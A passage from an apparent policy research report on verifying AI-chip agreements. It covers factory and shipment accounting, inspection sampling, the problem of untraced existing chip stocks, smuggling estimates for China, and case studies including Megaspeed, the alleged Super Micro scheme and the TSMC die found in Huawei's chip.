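Suppose an AI chip has one die and eight memory stacks, and a plant declares 415,000 finished chips. It should have used 3.32 million stacks. If the memory makers delivered 3.36 million and the plant has none left in stock, 40,000 stacks are unaccounted for, enough for 5,000 chips. Some packages fail after assembly, so the plant would have to keep those so that their stacks could be counted too.

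The number of packaging wafers gives a rougher check. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would need about 595,000 wafers in 2026 and could ship 5.4 million chips. That is roughly nine chips per wafer, although some of the wafers may be for other products. At that rate, 5,000 undeclared chips would need about 550 wafers, less than a thousandth of Nvidia's total and too few to detect by estimating capacity from outside. Morgan Stanley also expected TSMC to process only 510,000 of the wafers, so inspectors who watched TSMC alone would miss about one wafer in seven.

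Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes logic wafers, packaging and memory as in tight supply since 2023. This shortage helps the verifier, because a plant already running at full capacity cannot make secret chips without making fewer declared ones, and the customers waiting for those may notice. This check will weaken if suppliers build spare capacity.

### Inspectors and cameras in the plants

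Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking of production, but only three include inspections of fabs.

One of the three, by Scher and Thiergart, would use inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews. They estimated that this could be in place in less than a year, assuming political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. In 2024, fewer than 20 facilities made cutting-edge AI chips.

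Baker sketches a fuller system, offered as an illustration and not as a policy proposal. It has a separate answer to each way of making chips in secret:

- If a fab under-reports its output, instruments on the machines would record how much they process, and inspectors would look for undeclared purchases of materials.
- If a declared fab runs undeclared machines, inspectors would search for them and compare the building with its declared design to find secret rooms.
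- If someone builds a secret fab, intelligence agencies could look for the construction, and the verifier could watch the sales of companies that supply fabs.

Baker would also have inspectors monitor everything that leaves a fab. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles provides a precedent. As Scher and colleagues recount, it allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants, where inspectors could weigh departing vehicles and in some cases x-ray them. Inspectors at a fab would have to check bags as well as vehicles, because a wafer with 60 dies on it is only 30 centimetres across, while a missile needs a large lorry.

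Other proposals give more detail on what inspectors should look for. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests checking that a fab makes only authorised designs, or no more than a permitted number of chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests random visits to look for production lines making unregistered AI chips. Inspectors would also confirm that the manufacturing equipment is still at its registered plant and on its registered line.

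Scher and colleagues warn that a chip's function is hard to tell from its appearance, so it may not be obvious which chips are AI chips. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points to two features of today's AI chips that could help: a lot of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The memory is attached at the packaging plant, so an inspector there could recognise an AI chip more easily than an inspector at a fab, who would need to know the design.

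Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would start when factories make the memory and logic dies and continue through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation. The draft leaves the methods to an annex that nobody has written yet. Where monitoring is not feasible, production would have to stop. Koopmanschap and Barten think that this fallback is realistic because there are so few plants, and that a covert fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today.

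A worldwide balance would also need the cooperation of every country that makes AI chips, including China. Current American rules fall well short of what such a balance would require. Avellar and Grunewald describe quarterly reports that fabs must file with the US government, but these reports cover certain customers who design chips and don't count dies.

### Shipment, repair and destruction

After a chip leaves the plant, the verifier needs to know at all times who has it. Under a chain of custody, each holder signs for the chips it receives. If some go missing, Shavit would hold the most recent holder responsible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that this gives every company in the chain a reason to look for diversion. A reseller who signs for 500 chips without counting them would be responsible for any missing from the boxes.

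Tracking has to begin before the chips are finished. In 2023 Shavit noted that the plants that cut wafers into dies and package them were less concentrated than fabs, so wafers and dies need secure transport between sites. Later, when a builder such as Dell or Super Micro puts the chips into a server, the registry has to link each chip's number to the server's.

To check shipments, Avellar and Grunewald would pick chips at random and compare the export licence with the invoice, the shipping documents, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving report. This works best for direct sales by American companies. Following a chip through foreign resellers may require access to their records, and documents can be forged. Avellar and Grunewald expect such checks to be useful mainly against people of low to moderate sophistication. Baker would add cameras and satellite tracking for the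 vehicles.

An owner could also hide a theft by reporting the missing chips as broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. In a stock of a million chips, that would be 4,500 replacements. An owner who stole 390 chips and reported them as broken would raise the rate to 0.49 per cent. The study's figure is based on about five replacements a year, which is too few to show that 0.49 per cent is too high.

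The solution is to ask for the broken chip itself. The treaty draft keeps broken chips on the register until their destruction is certified, and forbids owners to salvage or resell parts without permission. Baker suggests having inspectors attend the destruction and using cameras when they are away. Owners could instead keep old chips in monitored storage until they are obsolete. That would avoid disputes about what was destroyed, but inspectors would have more chips to count in the meantime.

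### How many servers to check

The sampling formula that the IAEA uses for cans of plutonium works for servers too:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/m))

Here N is the number of servers on the list, m is the number missing or fake, and β is again the accepted chance of detecting none of them. If inspectors check n of the N servers, each missing or fake one has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping, so the chance that all m escape is about (1 − n/N)^m. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

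With 10,000 servers, 100 of them fake, and β at 5 per cent, inspectors must check about 295. The number rises steeply as the diversion gets smaller:

| Missing or fake servers out of 10,000 | Servers to check for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 |
| 100 | 295 |
| 49 | 593 |
| 10 | 2,589 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The row for 49 servers corresponds to stealing 390 H100s as whole servers of eight chips each. If a thief instead took two chips from each of 195 servers, inspectors could check about 152 servers, provided they examined all eight positions in each.

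Shavit assumes that an inspector can examine at least 1,000 chips a year, including tests for tampering. At that pace, ten inspectors would take almost three months to examine all eight chips in each of 295 servers. Checking only the chips' identities would presumably be faster.

Baker uses nearly the same formula to ask whether inspections could keep up with a much larger industry. If the world had 2.5 billion AI chips and a serious violation took 10,000 of them, inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of detection, or 58,000 if a violation took 100,000 chips. For comparison, Baker roughly estimates that IAEA inspectors examine 140,000 items a year.

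All these figures assume that an inspector who checks a fake recognises it. If inspectors recognise only half of the fakes they check, they will detect the diversion of 100 servers 77 per cent of the time with a sample of 295, instead of 95 per cent. If they never recognise replicas like those in the Super Micro case, no sample is large enough. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works and looking for signs that someone has moved the stickers. A stronger method is to screen by serial number first and then have the chip sign a message to confirm its identity.

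The inspectors must also choose the sample themselves, and the site must not have time to prepare. Baker suggests short-notice visits, with inspectors at the exits so nobody can move chips between rooms ahead of them. A site might also claim that a requested chip left the day before. To prevent this, rules could require sites to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a cheaper alternative to visits. The US government would pick chip numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to get them back in time. The government could lend replacements in the meantime. Staff would still need training to recognise replicas. An on-time delivery would show that the chip was probably in the right country, but not that it came from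 the right data centre.

Checking a sample of chips from the register can reveal that some are missing, but it cannot reveal chips that the register omits. To find those, Baker would have inspectors count the chips in a data centre room, read the numbers on some of them and look those up in the register. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need, though they note that this is difficult where a site has a mix of old and new chips.

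### Innocent gaps, and how to clear them

In the example at the start of this section, 600 chips were unaccounted for. An investigation might find the following:

- Goods in transit: 400 chips were on the road between two sites on the day of the count. The verifier clears them with the carrier's tracking data, and confirms their numbers when they arrive.
- Returns: a data centre sent 64 faulty chips back to the maker's repair depot but had not yet recorded it. The depot's records show the same 64 numbers, and inspectors can ask to see the chips.
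- Clerical errors: a clerk entered two eight-chip servers twice, so the books were 16 chips too high. A search for duplicate numbers finds them.
- Late records: 32 chips left the country on the last day of the quarter, but the paperwork arrived a week later. The customs filing and the foreign buyer's receipt confirm the date.
- Lawful small clusters: five universities each hold 16 H100s, which the treaty draft allows outside declared sites. Sales records identify the buyers, and a visit can confirm that they haven't pooled the chips.

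That leaves eight chips, or one server, unaccounted for. If the register is well kept, the inspectors know the chips' serial numbers and who last signed for them.

A thief could use any of these explanations as a cover story, so each needs chip numbers and a deadline. Chips still "in transit" at the next count need a better explanation.

Factory counts can also differ for innocent reasons. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives the example of Nvidia's Blackwell chips that were unfinished at the end of September 2025. They had used logic wafers but not yet packaging or memory, so the three counts for that quarter did not match. Inspectors can account for such a gap by counting unfinished chips at every plant on the same day.

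They also need to know who holds the stocks of finished chips. For Google and Amazon, it is their manufacturing partners rather than the companies themselves. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names Broadcom as Google's partner, and Marvell and Alchip among Amazon's.

Lawful small clusters are the hardest to account for, because nobody has to register them. Suppose a verifier can only estimate that a country has 20,000 chips in such clusters, with a standard error of 2,000. That error carries over to the balance, even if the factories counted every die. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, hiding 390 chips would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 to about 7 per cent. Scher and colleagues considered requiring owners to register every AI chip and every sale, but left this out of their draft. Such a rule would replace the estimate with a list of buyers whom inspectors could visit.

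## How much of the existing stock of AI chips can be traced?

A chip balance begins with an opening inventory, the number of chips that exist when accounting starts. Factories have already shipped millions of AI chips that nobody had to register, so a verifier would have to rely on the owners' counts or reconstruct that number from past sales.

### Why an error at the start persists

Suppose a country owns 100,000 AI chips when an agreement takes effect, declares 95,000 and hides the other 5,000. Inspectors visit the declared sites and find 95,000. Over the next year the country imports 20,000 chips, so its records list 115,000, and inspectors find 115,000. The two totals will match every year after that too, because neither includes the hidden chips.

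The verifier could instead estimate the opening stock from past sales. If the estimate is 100,000, the first balance shows 5,000 chips missing. But an honest country would show the same gap if it had scrapped 5,000 old chips before anyone asked for proof. And if the estimate has a standard error of 5 per cent, the gap is only one standard error, too small for an alarm. Later balances don't help, because they all start from the same estimate. If the verifier adopts the inspectors' count as the new opening stock, the records will no longer show a gap, even if the 5,000 chips are still hidden.

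The opening inventory also has to include parts. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes how the Chinese company Huawei built up a large stock of chip dies from TSMC. Huawei also stockpiled a year's worth of high-bandwidth memory after plans for American export controls leaked. If a verifier counted only finished chips on the first day, a company could later assemble such parts in an uninspected plant, and the counts of new dies and memory would show nothing missing.

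### What public data can trace

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimates, the most detailed available publicly, to see how much of the world's stock of AI chips an outsider can trace. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million "chips" to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

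These figures are in H100-equivalents rather than numbers of chips, as *Largest AI Data Center* makes clear. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with export rules for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts Chinese purchases at about 1.5 million H20s, which come to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. A newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which counts chips, estimated that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million and China 4.6 million. By that count, China has almost a quarter of the two countries' chips. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent of the world's computing power. Some of the difference may come from the sources rather than the units, but an inspector would be counting chips and would need to convert the count to H100-equivalents.

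The traced part is very concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. With the cloud company CoreWeave and the AI developer xAI, their combined holdings come to about 15.7 million. A verifier could therefore get records for more than three quarters of the world's AI computing power from these seven companies.

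Epoch AI estimated how much computing power each company bought, without records of individual chips. Nvidia discloses that about half of its data centre revenue comes from its largest customers. Epoch AI divided that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, checked the result against some of the companies' capital spending, and allowed for the lower prices that big buyers pay. For xAI, it worked backwards from the capacity of two large data centres. "Traced" therefore means that a company probably bought about that much computing power. The estimates don't show whether the company still has the chips or where they are.

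Much less is publicly known about where the chips are, though this is improving quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing 15 per cent of the stock. That figure probably dates from late 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. By September 2026 the database covered 44 per cent of the stock across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*. On December 3 Epoch AI put the

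figure at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

Some chips would not be in any working data centre on the day of the count. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but were running only 16 million. It assumes that chips take three months to go from sale to operation. On these figures, inspectors who visited only running data centres would have missed about a fifth of the stock.

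### Are a million missing?

Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remaining 4.5 million could be traced with more effort, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, since a cluster can't contain more chips than are missing in total.

The one million figure is a judgement rather than a calculation. To reach it, investigators would have to trace about 3.5 million of the 4.5 million, which is plausible. Epoch AI thinks that smaller cloud companies may own most of the Nvidia computing power without a listed owner, and these companies advertise what they rent out. Tesla alone has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. But the 1.12 million in China are listed only by country, and a verifier worried about a secret Chinese project would most want to know which companies hold them.

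The bound also assumes that the total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is right. If the true stock were 5 per cent larger, another million would be missing from everyone's figures. An error of that size would not be surprising, because most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the source of the total, have 90 per cent intervals whose upper ends are about 1.5 times the median. The database also leaves out smaller chip designers.

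The bound also assumes that the seven big owners still have the chips they bought. Epoch AI makes the same assumption, treating smuggled chips as coming from other buyers because most known smuggling routes run through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies.

The newer location data do not change the bound much. They probably cover mainly large sites whose owners Epoch AI could already name, so finding another such site locates some of the 15.7 million chips with named owners but does not reduce the 4.5 million without them. The 20.2 million total covers sales only to the end of 2025. If the untraced share has stayed the same since then, the number of untraced chips has grown with the stock.

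Even a perfect bound of a million chips would be loose, because that is more than 2,500 times the 390 H100s that could reach the treaty draft's banned training level in a month.

### Chips smuggled to China

Smuggled chips are the best-studied part of the missing stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. Koopmanschap and Barten's million could include the median estimate, but not the upper end of the interval.

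Epoch AI used two methods. The first starts at the point where chips leave legal supply chains. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about 25 per cent of smuggling had been detected, with a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote gives 10 to 60). It based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). This method gives a median of 530,000.

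The second method estimates sales on the black market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, and generally between 204 and 12,000 chips per vendor each year. It then added about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a middleman. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

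Epoch AI combined the two methods by averaging their simulated results, giving the first more weight. This narrowed the interval and put its lower limit at 290,000, higher than the limit from either method alone (180,000 and 230,000). The narrower interval would be justified if the two methods' errors were unrelated, but both rely on press reports and several cases appear in both, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

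Two earlier estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk added its own estimate for 2025. Epoch AI compares all three in both units, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets:

| Period | Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
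| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Total | ChinaTalk, using CNAS for 2024 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Total | Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

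The totals are closer when counted in chips than in H100-equivalents, mainly because Epoch AI thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were the newest and most powerful models. ChinaTalk's total also mixes units slightly, because it counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as an H100, although some were A100s, an older model with about a third of the power. Epoch AI's conversion would make ChinaTalk's total about 415,000.

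The rough agreement among the three estimates is only weak evidence that they are right, because they are far from independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its second method on the one CNAS used.

The ranges are wide mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply 125,000 in all, and a rate of 10 per cent would imply a million. A single new case can also change the estimate. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges.

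### Plan A's 98.5 per cent

A much more optimistic figure comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to move their AI chips into data centres that each side can audit. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most chips are in data centres too big to hide, and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, likewise say that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare.

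Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips under audit, which looks too high for China today. Epoch AI estimates that China has roughly two million H100-equivalents, so the United States would have to know the total to within about 30,000. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million wide. Governments could certainly do better than Epoch AI, which has no power to demand sales records, but those records wouldn't close the gap because smugglers use front companies to keep the real buyer out of them. China could declare the smuggled chips itself, but then the figure would depend on China's honesty.

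Friedman makes a similar objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The plan is supposed to provide verification without trust, but each side would still have to trust the other's opening declaration. Friedman adds that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track, although the scenario reaches almost complete accounting in about three years.

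Whether tracing 98.5 per cent of the chips is enough may depend on the plan. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project calculates a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5 per cent, which could be tolerable if the plan only has to stay ahead of secret projects. But 1.5 per cent of the 2025 stock is about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach the treaty draft's banned training level in about an hour if they all worked together. That could be disastrous under a treaty that bans the training run itself.

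### Older chips

The untraced share of the stock will shrink over time. According to Epoch AI, sales are growing so fast that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all AI computing power. If governments started tracking new chips two years before an agreement, they would already have records of most of the opening inventory.

The rest would be old chips with poor records. Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, and they don't subtract chips that owners have retired. An opening stock based on them would leave out some old chips that still work and include some that no longer do. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 198,000 A100s before the controls of October 2022. Together these have the computing power of only 62,000 H100s, but about 1,240 of them would match 390 H100s.

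A count can include existing chips, and Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start counting them and installing cameras immediately if they can enter the data centres. A chip without a secure identity is harder to tell from another of the same model, so an owner could show inspectors the same chip at two sites unless the inspectors visit both on the same day.

A chip that has no secret key cannot sign a check-in message, so a verifier can learn nothing from its silence. If the verifier exempts such chips, their owners can do what they like with them. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that devices outside the chip might do the monitoring instead, but call it an open question whether this would work in every case. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that owners could add to existing hardware, in principle using off-the-shelf components.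 It would need guards, access controls and inspections to make sure nobody had wired it up wrongly. That is practical in a large data centre but not for eight old chips in an office, so even a verifier who preferred check-ins would have to gather most old chips into declared sites and count them.

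## What happened when shipments were compared with sites?

Investigators, reporters and Nvidia have compared deliveries with sites for individual companies and orders. Most of these cases are still allegations. Nobody has yet drawn up a chip balance for a whole country.

### Megaspeed: 136,000 chips imported, 86,000 found

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based cloud company that was spun off from a Chinese games business. It buys Nvidia servers, puts them in Southeast Asian data centres and rents them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald (2026) explains in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that this arrangement is generally legal as long as neither the owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. US officials suspect that some of the chips were also physically moved to China. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

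The company started in 2023, so there is no old stock to argue about. According to Crypto News Navigator, Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, worth $4.6 billion. Late that year Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000. If Megaspeed had not lawfully exported or scrapped any, the number of unaccounted-for chips was

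U = 136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

That is more than a third of the imports. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China since the US government allowed their sale there in December 2025.

Nvidia's explanations have changed. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but gave no number. It later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said Nvidia "counted every one". Nvidia had also told US officials that it visited eight data centre operators, but two of them denied having any of Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia would not comment on the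 denials.

In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The gap will remain unresolved, at least in public, until someone publishes a count that can be matched with the import records.

An inventory check could come out clean with 50,000 chips missing if the inspectors' list left those chips out. Stanciuc reports that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through intermediaries, so the company may not have known about every delivery. Grunewald instead describes the 50,000 as chips that the audit failed to find, which would be stronger evidence of diversion.

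Whether the list is complete matters far more here than the size of the sample. Inspectors who picked seven chips at random from a full list of 136,000 would have had a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of the missing 50,000. If the list left those chips out, no sample from it could have included one.

Some of the gap may have innocent causes:

- Recent deliveries. In November 2025 alone, according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed brought in at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300s, and these could have been in boxes when the auditors came. But even if the audit missed all of them, about 32,500 chips would still be missing.
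- Double counting. A chip that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia would appear in both countries' import records, unless whoever added up the figures noticed.
- Repairs. Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacements. At the American supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year, 136,000 chips would need only about 600 replacements a year. That explains almost none of the gap, and it doesn't explain the November imports either.

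No authority has publicly established that Megaspeed diverted any chips. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity, and in June 2025 its agents checked the company in person with Singaporean police. On 23 November 2026, it moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place, and found no reports of criminal charges.

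The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Malaysia is looking into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). On 3 December Huang told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Nvidia says it did not knowingly sell to any company that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

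Check-ins would probably have raised an alarm earlier. A registry that started at the factory would have contained all 136,000 chips, no matter who resold them. If each chip had been required to send its first message within 60 days of delivery, a chip taken to China would have either sent no message or sent one from the wrong place, which a location test could have detected. For chips imported in 2023, that alarm could have come about two years before Nvidia's audit.

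A chip stored in a box in a Malaysian warehouse doesn't check in either, and Nvidia says the missing hardware was in warehouses. Check-ins would have given investigators a list of serial numbers to look for, but someone would still have had to open the boxes to look for them.

Nvidia has since moved in this direction. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, in early November 2026 the company was requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to register with its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to be official partners. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that by the end of the month Nvidia had said it would require all specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the system.

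### Super Micro: a count that came out right

The Super Micro indictment of March 2026, whose defendants include a Super Micro co-founder, alleges that a pass-through company bought about $2.5 billion of servers and sent servers on to China. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, that sum would buy roughly 74,000 chips. Replica servers allegedly misled auditors, including during a Commerce Department check.

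If the allegations are true, the Super Micro case is a bigger problem for counting than Megaspeed. The count at Megaspeed showed a gap, though people could argue about what it meant. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the auditors saw the equipment they expected, so a count based on their visits would have shown no chips missing. A matching count is therefore weak evidence unless inspectors also test that the chips work and are the right ones.

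If the real chips had stopped checking in, the missed check-ins would have exposed the swap after one check-in interval plus any grace period for late messages. If the chips had kept signing check-in messages from China, only a location test would have caught the swap.

The alleged role of insiders raises another problem for both methods. A server maker would help supply the registry's entries, recording which chips went into each server and where it sent the server. A verifier who relies on these records has no protection against the server maker's own staff. The chip maker's numbers and the buyer's receipts would provide a partial check, though the buyer may also be involved in the scheme.

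The charges remain allegations, and the investigation is still active. In early December 2026, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that US authorities had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in criminal investigations of chip smuggling. Bloomberg reported that the subpoenas concerned both Super Micro products and Megaspeed, according to the Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*, which carries the Reuters report. Super Micro says it is cooperating and that Megaspeed has never been its customer.

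### Orders too large for the site

A simpler check, comparing the order with Thailand's data centre capacity, might have stopped the alleged Super Micro scheme before most of the servers left. The buyer was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm. Grunewald points out that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred. An export official could have made this comparison before approving the order, without inspectors or serial numbers.

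Taiwanese prosecutors describe a related failure in a 2026 indictment over servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. A site allegedly passed inspection even though it lacked the capacity for the order. An inspector who confirms that a site contains a working data centre still has to check that it has enough power and cooling for the servers on order.

By Grunewald's figures, each megawatt can run at most about $25 million worth of servers. A 5-megawatt site could use about $125 million worth, so an order for $500 million would need a good explanation. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports would need more than 180 megawatts. Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025 that a gap between the company's declared data centre capacity and its imports had helped raise suspicion.

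This comparison can also cause false alarms, because companies often buy chips before their data centres are ready. Epoch AI estimates that about a fifth of the computing power companies had bought by the end of 2025 was not yet running. A modest mismatch is therefore normal, and a verifier would have to ask when the missing capacity was due to open. The comparison only shows whether the chips could fit, so it can also miss a smuggler who rents a large enough hall and never fills it.

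In the Taiwanese case, a check-in could not have raised an alarm sooner than a competent capacity check. Officials can compare an order with a site's capacity before the servers ship. A check-in raises an alarm only after delivery, when a chip fails to report from the site or reports from somewhere else. It could still have caught what the inspection missed, if the chips had the necessary hardware and someone had registered where they were supposed to be.

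### TSMC and Huawei: the right number, the wrong customer

US rules have restricted TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, was reported to have found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip. TSMC notified the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order reportedly matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

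In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS put the number of dies at more than two million. At 42 working dies per wafer, the figure from the earlier fab example, that would take nearly 48,000 wafers.

TSMC made those wafers openly for a paying customer, so its counts of wafers, dies and rejects could all have been accurate. Inspectors at the fab would have found no discrepancy. The false entry was the customer's name, which counting dies does not check.

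A chip balance could still have caught the problem if it had followed the dies after they left the fab. Inspectors could have asked Sophgo to show them two million dies, or the finished chips it had made from them. They could also have checked the packaging plant's records, which should show what happened to each die and who received the product. A verifier who counts dies only until they leave the fab would miss a case like this, however careful the count.

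Check-ins would probably not have helped. A bare die cannot send a message. If Huawei designed the die, it also chose the die's security features, and it had no reason to include a key for reporting to a foreign verifier. For check-ins to work here, fabs would have to refuse to make AI chips without approved check-in hardware, and they would have to recognise AI chips that customers described as something else.

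TechInsights could find the die because Huawei's chips were on the market, where an outside firm could get one. A government that kept such chips for a secret project would not sell them, so a verifier could not count on finding them this way.

The Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

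### Trade records and loan papers

Investigators have found other cases without counting chips at a site. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or $268,000 each on average, which is close to the price of one server with eight H100s.

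Shipments that small would be hard to notice in a national chip balance. Yet fifty such servers contain 400 chips, slightly more than the 390 H100s in the earlier examples. C4ADS found the shipments because it could read individual trade records. It says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since it used six months of government records and counted only chips the documents explicitly mentioned.

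Financing documents are another source of evidence. According to Chinese filings that Grunewald describes, an online liquor seller's subsidiary sold banned Nvidia servers to a company that distributes drones, and that company rents them out in China to Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, a check-in with a location test could have exposed these servers much earlier, because the chips were running where they should not have been. The owners could have kept the chips offline to avoid the test, but the chips would then have missed their check-ins.

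Singapore has also brought charges. In November 2026 it charged an executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware. It has also accused the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, of running a smuggling operation. The Aperia executive has pleaded not guilty. According to Grunewald, in most of the alleged smuggling cases a little-known company orders far more chips than it has a clear business use for, and gets them anyway. A verifier could look for that pattern in sales records before visiting any sites.

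### How long discovery took

The public record gives only rough dates for most of these cases. In the table, an indictment counts as the first sign if no earlier sign is public, although investigators must have known something before they brought charges.

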